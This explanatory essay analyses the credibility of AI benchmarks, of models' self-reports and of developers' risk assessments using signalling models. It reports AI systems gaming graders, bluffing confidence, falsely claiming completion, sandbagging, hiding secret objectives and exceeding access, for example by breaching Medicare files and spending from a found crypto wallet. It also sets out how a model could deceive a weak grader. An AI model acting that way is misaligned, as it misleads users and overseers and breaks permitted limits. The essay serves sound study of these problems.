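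Felicis also calls Arena the most reliable independent signal of what models can do, but it has a financial interest in saying so. Like the credit rating agencies, Arena collects fees from companies whose products it rates. These fees give Arena a reason to avoid anything that would offend its largest customers, such as publishing all of their private scores, though they don't show that payment buys a better rank.

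Branford and Kraft describe a similar problem with FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark made by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for its creation, but neither party disclosed this until after OpenAI had announced a strong score for its o3 model. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. The promise being verbal isn't evidence that OpenAI broke it, but readers of the score didn't know they were relying on a promise.

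Branford and Kraft argue that growing awareness of such flaws has not made benchmarks less important, partly because nothing better is available. A company may follow a ranking it doubts because its investors and customers follow it too, so a ranking can stay influential even after it becomes much less informative.

Audiences also appear to discount the scores. IT之家 reports that companies are no longer satisfied with standardised test results and want to know which model suits their own work. A buyer that runs its own trials can use a public ranking to draw up a shortlist and then ignore small differences in rank. Smaller customers who can't afford trials may still take the rankings literally. Nobody appears to have measured whether buyers discount the scores by the right amount, as Malmendier and Shanthikumar did for investors.

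### A ranking for good conduct

On the day it announced its October funding, Arena launched its Alignment Index, which compares how often AI agents misbehave while working for real users. The first edition covered 27 models and 90,000 sessions. Arena counts unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims of completion.

The sessions come from Arena's Agent Mode, which assigns each one to a random model without telling the user which. Developers therefore can't steer their models towards easy users, and users can't readily favour a model by name. Arena said in its funding announcement that fixed benchmarks stop working once models can tell they are being tested, and using real work helps with this problem.

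Arena named GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the best performers and reported that newer generations generally did better. It also found that leading models still deleted files without permission and claimed to have made checks they hadn't. The ranking differs from rankings of ability. IT之家 reported that a Claude Fable model came ninth in the preliminary list, whereas Claude Fable 5.2 led Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) by 107 points in November.

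Models are hard to rank precisely on rare failures. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2 per cent of 8,600 coding sessions. If 90,000 sessions were divided equally among the models on Arena's index, each would have about 3,300. At a 2 per cent rate, each model would have about 67 such failures. The margin of error on its failure rate would be about half a percentage point either way, so a model that fails in 2 per cent of sessions would be hard to tell apart from one that fails in 1.5 per cent.

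A good place on this index could help a developer win cautious customers, so developers now have a reason to game it. They could do so without making their models more honest, because the index counts only the failures that Arena detects. Suppose a model makes false claims in 4 per cent of sessions and Arena catches half of them, so the recorded rate is 2 per cent. The developer can halve that to 1 per cent by training the model to make half as many false claims, or to make false claims that are half as likely to be caught. Both models would get the same score, but the second would be more dangerous than the original, because users would probably miss more of its false claims too.

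Arena's ability rankings may even reward a model for convincingly but falsely reporting that it finished a task. One of their measures is how often users confirm that a task is done, and a user who believes the report will confirm it. The Alignment Index helps offset this if its checks are better than the user's own.

The quality of those checks also depends on who makes them. A week before the launch, Arena published research showing that AI judges prefer their own responses 70 per cent more often than humans do. If AI models help identify failures in the sessions, they might be too lenient towards models like themselves. Arena would need to compare the models' verdicts with human ones, and preferably publish the comparison for each developer's models.

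### When a benchmark wears out

Arena can stay in use partly because its users keep asking new questions, while a fixed set of problems becomes less useful over time. In February 2026, OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults, 18 months after releasing it. Branford and Kraft note a suspicion that developers chose training examples that closely resembled problems in SWE-bench, the larger collection from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn. But a benchmark can become useless even if nobody cheats. Godey and colleagues showed that ordinary quality filters favoured leaked test questions.

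Replacing a benchmark limits how long a gamed score can mislead people, but it may do little to discourage gaming. Suppose preparing a model for a particular test costs a developer 6 and the higher score earns it 1 a month. If the test is used for 18 months, the developer gains 12. To deter the developer, the operator would have to replace the test within six months, with one for which the same preparation was no use. A developer that expects a test to be replaced soon also has less reason to protect its credibility, like the senders in earlier examples who were near the end of a relationship.

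When a gamed test has to be replaced, most of the harm falls on people other than the developers who gamed it. Someone has to write and check the new problems, researchers can no longer compare new results directly with old ones, and customers may have chosen the wrong model before anyone noticed that the old test had failed. The developers have already benefited by then. Replacement is therefore mainly a burden that gaming creates, and it limits gaming only when it comes before developers can gain enough to justify the effort of preparing for the test.

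On the whole, the record since April 2025 best fits the second account, in which gaming continues and the audience makes allowances. Concern for its reputation didn't stop Meta from gaming, and the main pressure for better conduct has come from outside researchers and changes to the rules. Trust in Arena didn't break down, although individual benchmarks have stopped being useful one after another. The system keeps going because people keep repairing or replacing the tests. For its agent rankings, Arena says it will add new measures and retire those that "age out of relevance".

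## Whether a model's reports about itself can be trusted

Arena's new index counts false claims that a task is finished, which can mislead a user only after she has delegated the task. A model also estimates beforehand how likely it is to succeed, and the user may rely on that estimate to decide whether to delegate. *The Confidence Game*, by Raghu Arghal, Saswati Sarkar and Shirin Saeedi Bidokhti, models what happens when an AI agent earns a fee every time a user delegates.

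### Paid to sound confident

In each of two rounds, the user has a task that she can do herself or delegate to an agent. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it, and reports high or low confidence. An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most, and it collects the fee even if it fails. More able agents find more of their tasks easy. The user doesn't know how honest or able her agent is, and she sees how well it does only if she delegates.

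Strategic agents can't all report honestly in equilibrium. If the user expected them to, she would take high confidence as proof that the task was easy and blame any failure on bad luck, since even easy tasks sometimes go wrong. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and fail without losing any trust. The chance of detection in the honesty condition for repeated dealings would be zero, so any gain would make the lie worthwhile. Admitting low confidence would even harm the agent's reputation, because the user would take a hard task as a sign of low ability.

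Failures start to count against the agent once the user expects some bluffing. Suppose the agent succeeds on 30 per cent of hard tasks and a single failure would make the user stop trusting it. A bluff then earns the fee now but loses the next one 70 per cent of the time. The agent bluffs on every hard task if the present fee is worth more to it than 70 per cent of the next one. If it's worth less, the agent bluffs only some of the time. Beyond that point, making the agent more patient doesn't reduce its bluffing and only changes how often the user forgives a failure.

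The more the user trusts the agent, the more often it bluffs, just as a better reputation allows the health agency in Mathevet and colleagues' model to lie more. An agent whose reputation would survive a failure bluffs on every hard task.

### When a confident report is worth acting on

Strategic agents have no future trust to protect in the final round, so they report high confidence on every task. Suppose a finished task is worth 10 to the user, doing it herself takes effort she values at 6, and the agent charges 2. The agent succeeds on 90 per cent of easy tasks and 30 per cent of hard ones. The user gets 4 if she does the task herself and 10*p* − 2 if she delegates, where *p* is the agent's chance of success. She therefore delegates if *p* is at least 0.6.

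If half the agents are honest and half the tasks are easy, then out of 100 tasks the user hears "high" for all 50 easy ones and for the 25 hard ones that go to strategic agents. Two-thirds of the confident reports are true, so the chance of success after one is

2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7,

and she delegates. If only 20 per cent of agents are honest and 30 per cent of tasks are easy, she hears "high" for 30 easy tasks and 56 hard ones. The chance of success is then about 0.51, and she does better to ignore the report and do the task herself.

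She needs 0.6, which is halfway between 0.3 and 0.9, so she delegates if at least half of the confident reports are true. When 30 per cent of tasks are easy, she is in the same position as the judge who faced the prosecutor, and she can again tolerate a lying rate of up to 3/7. At least four in seven agents would therefore have to be honest for her to rely on any of them.

The table shows how much the user gains per task from having the agent available, compared with doing everything herself.

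| Honest agents | Easy tasks | Every report is true | Strategic agents bluff and she believes them | Strategic agents bluff and she allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.90 | −0.78 | 0 |

In the first row, knowing about the bluffing doesn't help her, because a confident report is still worth acting on. She loses half the possible gain because she can't tell the 50 easy tasks from the 25 hard ones. In the second row, she can avoid the loss of 0.78 by never delegating, but she still misses out on the 0.90 that honest reports would have brought her.

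### A language model plays the agent

The researchers had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, play the agent. In the prompt, they told it that it was a strategic agent, instructed it to maximise its fees, and gave its true chance of success, which was either 85 or 15 per cent. They collected about 4,000 reports in 100 situations, which differed in what the user believed about the agent and how much weight the agent was to put on each round.

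The model claimed high confidence on 98 per cent of the tasks it would probably complete, and on 56 per cent of those it would probably fail. It bluffed often, but less than the theory predicts. In one group of situations where a strategic agent should always bluff, the model did so 72 per cent of the time.

The researchers also had the model state the payoff it expected from each report, which helps explain the difference. In situations where the user was certain to delegate after a confident report, the model put the chance at 68 per cent on average. Where its reputation was secure, it expected to earn less than half of the next fee. When its stated payoffs favoured one report, it chose that report 95 per cent of the time. So the model seems to have held back from bluffing mainly because it underestimated the user's trust, and a model that estimated her trust more accurately might bluff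 more.

The experiment can't show how often models bluff when nobody tells them to be strategic. The model claimed high confidence on 56 to 86 per cent of hard tasks, depending on which of five wordings of the prompt it was given.

In a second experiment, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and reported its confidence in each answer. When the researchers asked the questions outside the game, its confidence averaged 82 per cent and it got 73 per cent of them right. When the same questions were part of the game, average confidence rose to 86 per cent and accuracy fell to about 67 per cent. The researchers couldn't explain the fall in accuracy. The reports also became less informative. The gap in average confidence between right and wrong answers shrank from 29 percentage points to 14, and the model reported complete certainty 56 per cent of the time.

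The researchers then calculated how much users would lose over two rounds from the behaviour in the first experiment. A user who believed every report would lose 68 per cent of the gains from delegation. Even a user who knew exactly how strategic agents report could recover only 29 per cent of that loss. She would still lose about 48 per cent of the gains, because the reports no longer contain the information needed to recover the rest.

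Knowing how agents report helps a user least when most of them are honest. She can recover at most 5 per cent of the loss if nine agents in ten are honest, compared with 41 per cent if one in ten is. Greater ability reduces the harm but doesn't remove it. If every agent is strategic, a user who believes the reports would be better off with no agent when fewer than 64 per cent of agents are able, and she still loses 36 per cent of the gains when all of them are.

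These losses depend partly on the assumption that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, where about two-thirds of the 68 per cent loss occurs. The researchers measured only first-round reports.

### A separate reward for honesty

The fee in this game rewards the agent for sounding confident. A developer can instead try to train a model so that it gains nothing by lying. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes one way to do this. After the model answers a request, it receives a further instruction to write a confession. In the confession, the model lists what its answer should have done, assesses whether the answer did each of those things, and mentions any doubts.

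During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a programming test keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives an additional reward for admitting it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. The share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher, because the model didn't break its instructions every time. If it broke them in 40 per cent of cases, for example, it would have left 11 per cent of its violations unconfessed.

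The judge that scores confessions also makes mistakes, so a model might learn to deceive it too. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the reward. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming task and a 50 per cent chance of tricking the grader with a fake solution, so it earns more by cheating. If it then denies cheating in its confession, the judge might believe it half the time. But a true confession can show exactly how the model cheated, and the judge only has to check that account. The model earns more by confessing than by denying if the judge accepts more than half of such confessions.

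By this argument, even a weak judge can reward honesty, as long as it accepts true confessions more often than false denials. A judge that accepted 90 per cent of true confessions but 95 per cent of false denials would reward lying. The argument is less convincing for misconduct that leaves little evidence, such as deliberately trying less hard.

OpenAI tested the argument by deliberately using a weak judge to grade both answers and confessions. The tasks set the number of words in each sentence. One asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that were not 12 words long. As training continued, the judge missed more of the violations in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model was admitting nearly all of its violations.

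Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. In most tests, the trained model was more likely to describe its misbehaviour as a failure to follow instructions. The exception was a test for sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), in which the model reads that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above 50 per cent, so it has a reason to give wrong answers. After training, fewer of its confessions on this test counted as full admissions.

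The researchers found that in most of the failed confessions, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to stay below the limit. They consider these cases borderline. But the motive matters a great deal when judging how capable the model is, because an evaluator who doesn't know it could mistake the wrong answers for a lack of ability.

### Honesty or thoroughness

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubts that confession training has made models more honest. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed well without the training. OpenAI examined the failed confessions and found no deliberate omissions before or after training. If the model wasn't lying to begin with, its confessions probably improved by becoming more thorough. The OpenAI researchers accept that they didn't choose their tests to tempt the model into lying in its confessions, but they think honesty may have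 improved as well.

Marks sees better evidence for training that corrects real lies. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. The model answered wrongly in half of them, and in all of them it then truthfully stated whether its answer had been right. They then gave the model long tasks with an objective it was told to keep secret, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more. The model never admitted to a secret objective without the training, but nearly always did with it when asked directly. The trained model made false confessions in at most 1 per cent of cases and pursued the secret objectives as successfully as before.

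According to Marks, the effect almost disappeared when the researchers trained the model only on the truthful admissions and not the wrong answers. The model was already truthful about such errors when asked, so this training had no dishonesty to correct. His own group trained models to report truthfully on their lies and found that average honesty in five other settings rose from 27 to 52 per cent. The group also tried to create a special channel for honest reports, similar to OpenAI's confessions, but this worked no better than training for honesty in general.

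The weak-judge experiment may be better evidence for confessions, because the model did learn to cheat during training. But OpenAI didn't repeat the experiment without rewarding confessions, so it's hard to know how much difference the reward made. Marks suspects a model that learns to cheat may get better at reporting it even without that reward.

### The grader in place of the customer

A seller with a reputation is honest because customers remember being cheated. A language model often starts a conversation with no record of earlier ones, and it doesn't receive what users pay. If users stop trusting the model, its developer may lose sales and change the training, but only in response to false reports that users notice. During training, the pressure on the model comes from the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

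Suppose the grader gives a reward of 0.2 for an honest admission of failure. A false claim of success earns 1 if the grader misses it and nothing if the grader catches it. Training then favours false claims unless the grader catches more than 80 per cent of them. If the grader also deducts 1 for each false claim it catches, catching more than 40 per cent is enough. The grader scores each report separately, so any penalty for a lie has to come from that report's score.

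This kind of training might make a model honest only when it expects the grader to reward honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

A capable model might treat a prompt describing the grader's preferences as false or as a test. So the researchers trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For some copies, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. For other copies, they said that the grader rewarded honesty, while the leaders wanted the task finished at any cost.

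Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could complete the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the copies kept the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards honesty | Grader rewards finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 76% | 60% |
| Late in training | 91% | 13% |

If the developers tested both versions under conditions where honesty seemed to earn the reward, the later one would look more honest. But its honesty depends much more than the earlier version's on what it expects the grader to reward, so a good result on such a test is weaker evidence about it.

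Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator. They also gave the copies conflicting information about what different parties preferred on trivial matters, such as which kind of quotation marks to use in code. As training progressed, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over those of users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the model's choices changed much less. This suggests that training made the grader more important to the model's decisions, not just that it made the model more responsive to the documents.

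The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and safety training might have changed the results. Both sets of documents also made the early version keep its promise more often than before, perhaps as a side effect of drawing attention to honesty.

These results are compatible with OpenAI's. A model that tries to satisfy the grader will confess truthfully if it expects the grader to reward true confessions. It may stop if it concludes that nobody is grading it, or that the grader rewards something else. Truthful confessions during training don't rule this out, because a model that is honest only for the reward would make the same confessions as one that is honest regardless.

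### Small matters and large ones

A strategic sender may tell the truth on small matters so that people believe it when more is at stake. A model can also become less honest as the stakes rise without planning to, because training affects its reports mainly in common situations that a grader can check. High-stakes decisions may hardly ever come up in training, in which case the model's honesty depends on how well it generalises from more ordinary cases.

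Li and colleagues' results are encouraging on this point, because training on simple factual errors led the model to reveal secrets it had been told to keep. But the researchers had supplied those secrets, and the model lost nothing by revealing them.

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) gave models dilemmas and varied the loss that honesty would bring. In one, a manager praises an employee for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the employee a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. Models favoured the honest option about 80 per cent of the time when they had to answer immediately, but tended to do so less as the loss grew. They chose it more often when they reasoned first, whereas earlier studies had found that people tend to become less honest when they have time to think.

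The reasoning did little to predict dishonest choices. The researchers removed the final decision from one model's reasoning and asked another model to predict it. The predictions were right for about 97 per cent of the honest choices but only 53 per cent of the dishonest ones, close to chance. But the models were giving advice about imaginary money, and they may behave differently when reporting on their own work.

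*DecepEval* (2026) studied deceptive reports by AI agents, including in tasks where the agents used software tools. In those tasks, incentives led to more deception than any other condition for eight of the nine models, while pressure had the smallest effect for seven of the nine. So a user might have more reason to check a report when the agent stands to gain from success than when it faces a penalty for failure.

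Models don't always deceive more when the stakes are higher. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) examined this in Llama-3.3-70B, using several sets of examples. Deception clearly rose with the stakes in two of them. In another, the model seemed more likely to report rule violations when they were more serious. The researchers considered the overall relationship very unclear.

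Training for honesty may also have a limited effect when a model has an incentive to deceive. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a model that invented a store-credit policy to avoid refunding a customer. After training for honesty, it paid the refund and made no false claim. But for one model in the study, the training lowered the rate of deception only from 21 per cent to 17 or 18 per cent.

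OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that finding no failures in its tests doesn't show that the model will be reliable in other settings. A user's own checks have the same limit. If she checks 1,000 of a model's reports on small tasks and finds none false, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.3 per cent of its reports on such tasks are false. Those checks don't justify the same confidence about a task with much higher stakes, so there she would need to check the work itself, for example by running the tests again.

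## Whether public risk assessments can be trusted

Hardly anyone outside a developer can repeat its risk assessment, whereas a user who doubts a coding agent's report can run the tests again. The developer decides which dangers to test for, how hard to push the model, what result counts as alarming and how to word the conclusion. It also earns money if the conclusion allows a release. Since catastrophes are rare, events seldom prove the assessment wrong.

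Rosenstock's *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) covers an earlier stage, when developers mostly offered ethical principles and fairness scores. She argued that a statement of good intentions works as a signal only if the developers who make it also behave better. She also asked how easily a developer could send a signal without doing what it implies.

Today's assessments contain much more evidence, but the evidence doesn't always support the conclusion. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rated the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research as "very low", partly based on a survey about how people used them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only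 because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's report.

### Reasons to understate and to exaggerate

A developer that wants to play down a danger can often do so without saying anything false. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic said there that the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

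METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks a "dramatic acceleration" threshold has been crossed. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. When the uncertainty is that large, a developer can choose which side of a threshold to report being on.

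Other critics think developers exaggerate the danger. The computer scientist Andrew Ng said in 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it wanted rules that would suit it better than its rivals. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that predictions of doom add to the same hype as promises of utopia, because both make the technology look immensely powerful.

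Both motives can affect the same document. The most profitable message for a developer is probably that its model is extremely capable and its safeguards work. If so, readers should be most suspicious of claims about safeguards and give the most weight to admissions that a safeguard failed. Anthropic made such an admission in August, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses, and as a result gave chemical and biological risks a worse rating than before.

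Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, takes public risk assessments seriously but no longer literally. He expects a developer to change or ignore a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, but to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed the threshold. A reader who shares this view already discounts the signal, and how much depends on how far they trust the developer's judgement.

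### Whether admitting bad news buys belief

A developer may try to earn trust by publishing things it could have kept quiet. After a hack of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI set up a public page of cases in which its AI agents misbehaved. The page listed 19 cases by mid-October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online and had no permission to use.

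An admission should count for more when the developer could have kept quiet. Suppose a reader thinks a developer is equally likely to be candid or guarded. A candid developer publishes 90 per cent of the embarrassing incidents it finds, and a guarded one publishes 30 per cent. A voluntary admission then raises the reader's confidence that the developer is candid from 50 to 75 per cent. If outsiders already know about the incident, both kinds of developer will admit it, so the admission doesn't help the reader tell them apart. If outsiders uncover an incident that the developer had found but not published, the reader's confidence falls from 50 to 12.5 per cent.

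OpenAI's disclosures are hard to place on this scale because outsiders were investigating too. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the research lab Transluce published its own findings the same day. Transluce had found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. It had also given OpenAI new details about incidents that were already known.

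The best-known case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a government health portal, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026). OpenAI didn't know about it for months (Forlini, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, 2026), and the Australian government learned of it only in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and criticised the delay. OpenAI's admission seems to have won it little goodwill in Australia.

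Outsiders can't tell from a delay alone whether a developer hid an incident or failed to notice it. The difference matters for judging the developer's honesty, but much less for judging its risk assessments. A developer that assessed its agents in July without knowing about the breach could have sincerely rated them safer than they were.

Pressure to disclose can also discourage developers from looking. Suppose a developer loses 1 point of reputation for an incident it publishes itself and 5 for one that outsiders find first. If it doesn't monitor its agents, it has nothing to publish, so it loses less by not looking unless outsiders would find more than one incident in five. Investigations like Transluce's raise that share, which makes monitoring more worthwhile. Readers can help by not judging developers only by how many incidents they report, since a developer that reports none may not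 have looked. OpenAI says it has extended its monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, so it may report more incidents even if its agents behave better.

### What a false statement can cost

Fines could discourage misleading assessments even if the audience never loses trust. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, bars developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

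If a developer has a 10 per cent chance of having to pay, the expected fine is at most $100,000. By itself, that deters only false statements worth less than $100,000 to the developer, which is probably very little compared with the value of releasing a leading model. In Kartik's model, exaggeration stops growing because bigger lies cost more. The cap weakens this limit, because once a statement is bad enough to earn the maximum fine, making it worse doesn't increase the fine.

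The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary and has no fines of its own, but the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground for a fine is giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. With the same 10 per cent chance of paying that maximum, the expected fine would be €30 million.

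The authorities would first have to show that a statement was false or misleading, which is difficult for a claim like "the risk is low". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that these laws largely don't define how to assess risk. The European code calls for "state of the art" methods, but experts don't agree on what those are. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

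Fines are therefore more likely to deter false statements of fact, such as a claim that a developer ran a test or switched on a safeguard, than overconfident judgements. A developer worried about fines could report the facts accurately and still draw an overly optimistic conclusion. For example, describing an estimate of 1.97 as "not yet" 2 would probably not lead to a fine under either law.

Verification is hardest for models that developers use only internally, because no customer ever tries them. SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but doesn't specify what information about that use they must disclose. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, try to fill this gap. They give priority to four disclosures:

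- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones
- what safeguards are in place
- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond
- what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how

Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the details.

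Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check the report. But they think the incentive to mislead is weak because developers have to publish their safety frameworks, and regulators can hold that record against them later. The prospect of being held to that record deters a developer only if the truth is likely to come out. SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that didn't notice a June incident until September could still report it on time.

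### Who can change an outside report

Outside assessors can find problems without waiting for a disaster. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But the public usually sees only what assessors publish, so it matters who can alter their reports.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for independence, including that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

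In November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the assessors credible but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

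Letting a developer veto a report would damage its credibility most, because the developer could suppress every bad report. Credibility here means freedom from interference, as in the central bank model. Letting a developer limit the scope gives it some of the prosecutor's power to choose what to investigate. A delay can make a report useless even if the wording stays the same. If a newer model replaces the one under review after six months, a warning delayed by three months misses half the period in which it could have helped.

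Redactions do less damage if the assessor can say that they affected something important. The earlier regulator, for example, thinks nine models in ten are safe but wants to be 99 per cent sure before approving one. If the developer secretly removes the decisive evidence from 20 per cent of the reports on unsafe models, those reports look reassuring. The regulator can then be only 97.8 per cent sure that a model with a reassuring report is safe, so it can't approve any.

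Suppose the assessor marks every report that has an important redaction, and the developer also redacts 30 per cent of the reports on safe models to protect trade secrets. If the assessor makes no other mistakes, the regulator can approve every model whose report is reassuring and unmarked. When a reassuring report is marked, the regulator is 93 per cent sure the model is safe, so it asks to see the missing evidence. The developer still removes as much from the reports on unsafe models as before, but the regulator can now rely on 70 per cent of the reports on safe ones.

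METR has this right to flag redactions, and it needed it in November. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk freely, and it listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

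Earlier redactions seem to have mattered less. Sato wrote that the redactions in METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 had no effect on its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Evaluators with deeper access may see more evidence that a company wants to keep secret. The November conclusions may be sound, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

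A developer can also influence a report without redacting anything, if the assessor leaves out criticism for fear of losing its access. A redaction notice wouldn't reveal that omission. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

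METR's record is some evidence against this worry. In May it said publicly that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and by October Anthropic had given it more access. But METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk both in May and in its review of the August report. A better test would be how Anthropic treated METR after a finding that hindered a major release.

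### Informed judgement or a fixed plan

*Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) compares two ways of reviewing the auditors who check companies' accounts. In the first, a knowledgeable reviewer looks at a finished audit and then decides how thoroughly to investigate. American auditors used to review one another this way. In the second, an inspector without inside knowledge commits to a level of checking before the audit begins. This represents the public inspections the United States introduced after a 2002 law.

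In their model, half of all projects are bad. An auditor detects a bad project with probability *β*, at a cost of ½*kβ*², and otherwise wrongly approves it. If an inspection then exposes the mistake, which happens with probability *a*, the auditor loses *L*. The auditor's best effort is therefore

*β* = *aL* / (2*k*).

Inspecting costs ½*ca*², and a bad project that gets through costs investors *I*. A reviewer who chooses *a* after the approval sets it to *I*/*c* times the probability that the approval was wrong. The table shows the results when *L*/*k* and *I*/*c* are both 0.8.

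| Type of inspection | Bad projects the auditor detects | Wrong approvals the inspection exposes | Bad projects that get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided afterwards, no inside knowledge | 15% | 37% | 54% |
| Committed in advance | 19% | 48% | 42% |
| Decided afterwards, perfect knowledge | 32% | 80% | 14% |

A reviewer with no inside knowledge expects most approvals to be correct, and so doesn't check very hard. The auditor anticipates this and makes less effort. Committing in advance to a fixed plan for checking solves that problem, but the reviewer then puts as much effort into checking good projects as bad ones. A reviewer who already knows which approvals are wrong can concentrate on those. In this example, a reviewer who uses judgement lets fewer bad projects through than a fixed plan would, if the reviewer knows beforehand whether an approval is correct more than about 27 per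 cent of the time.

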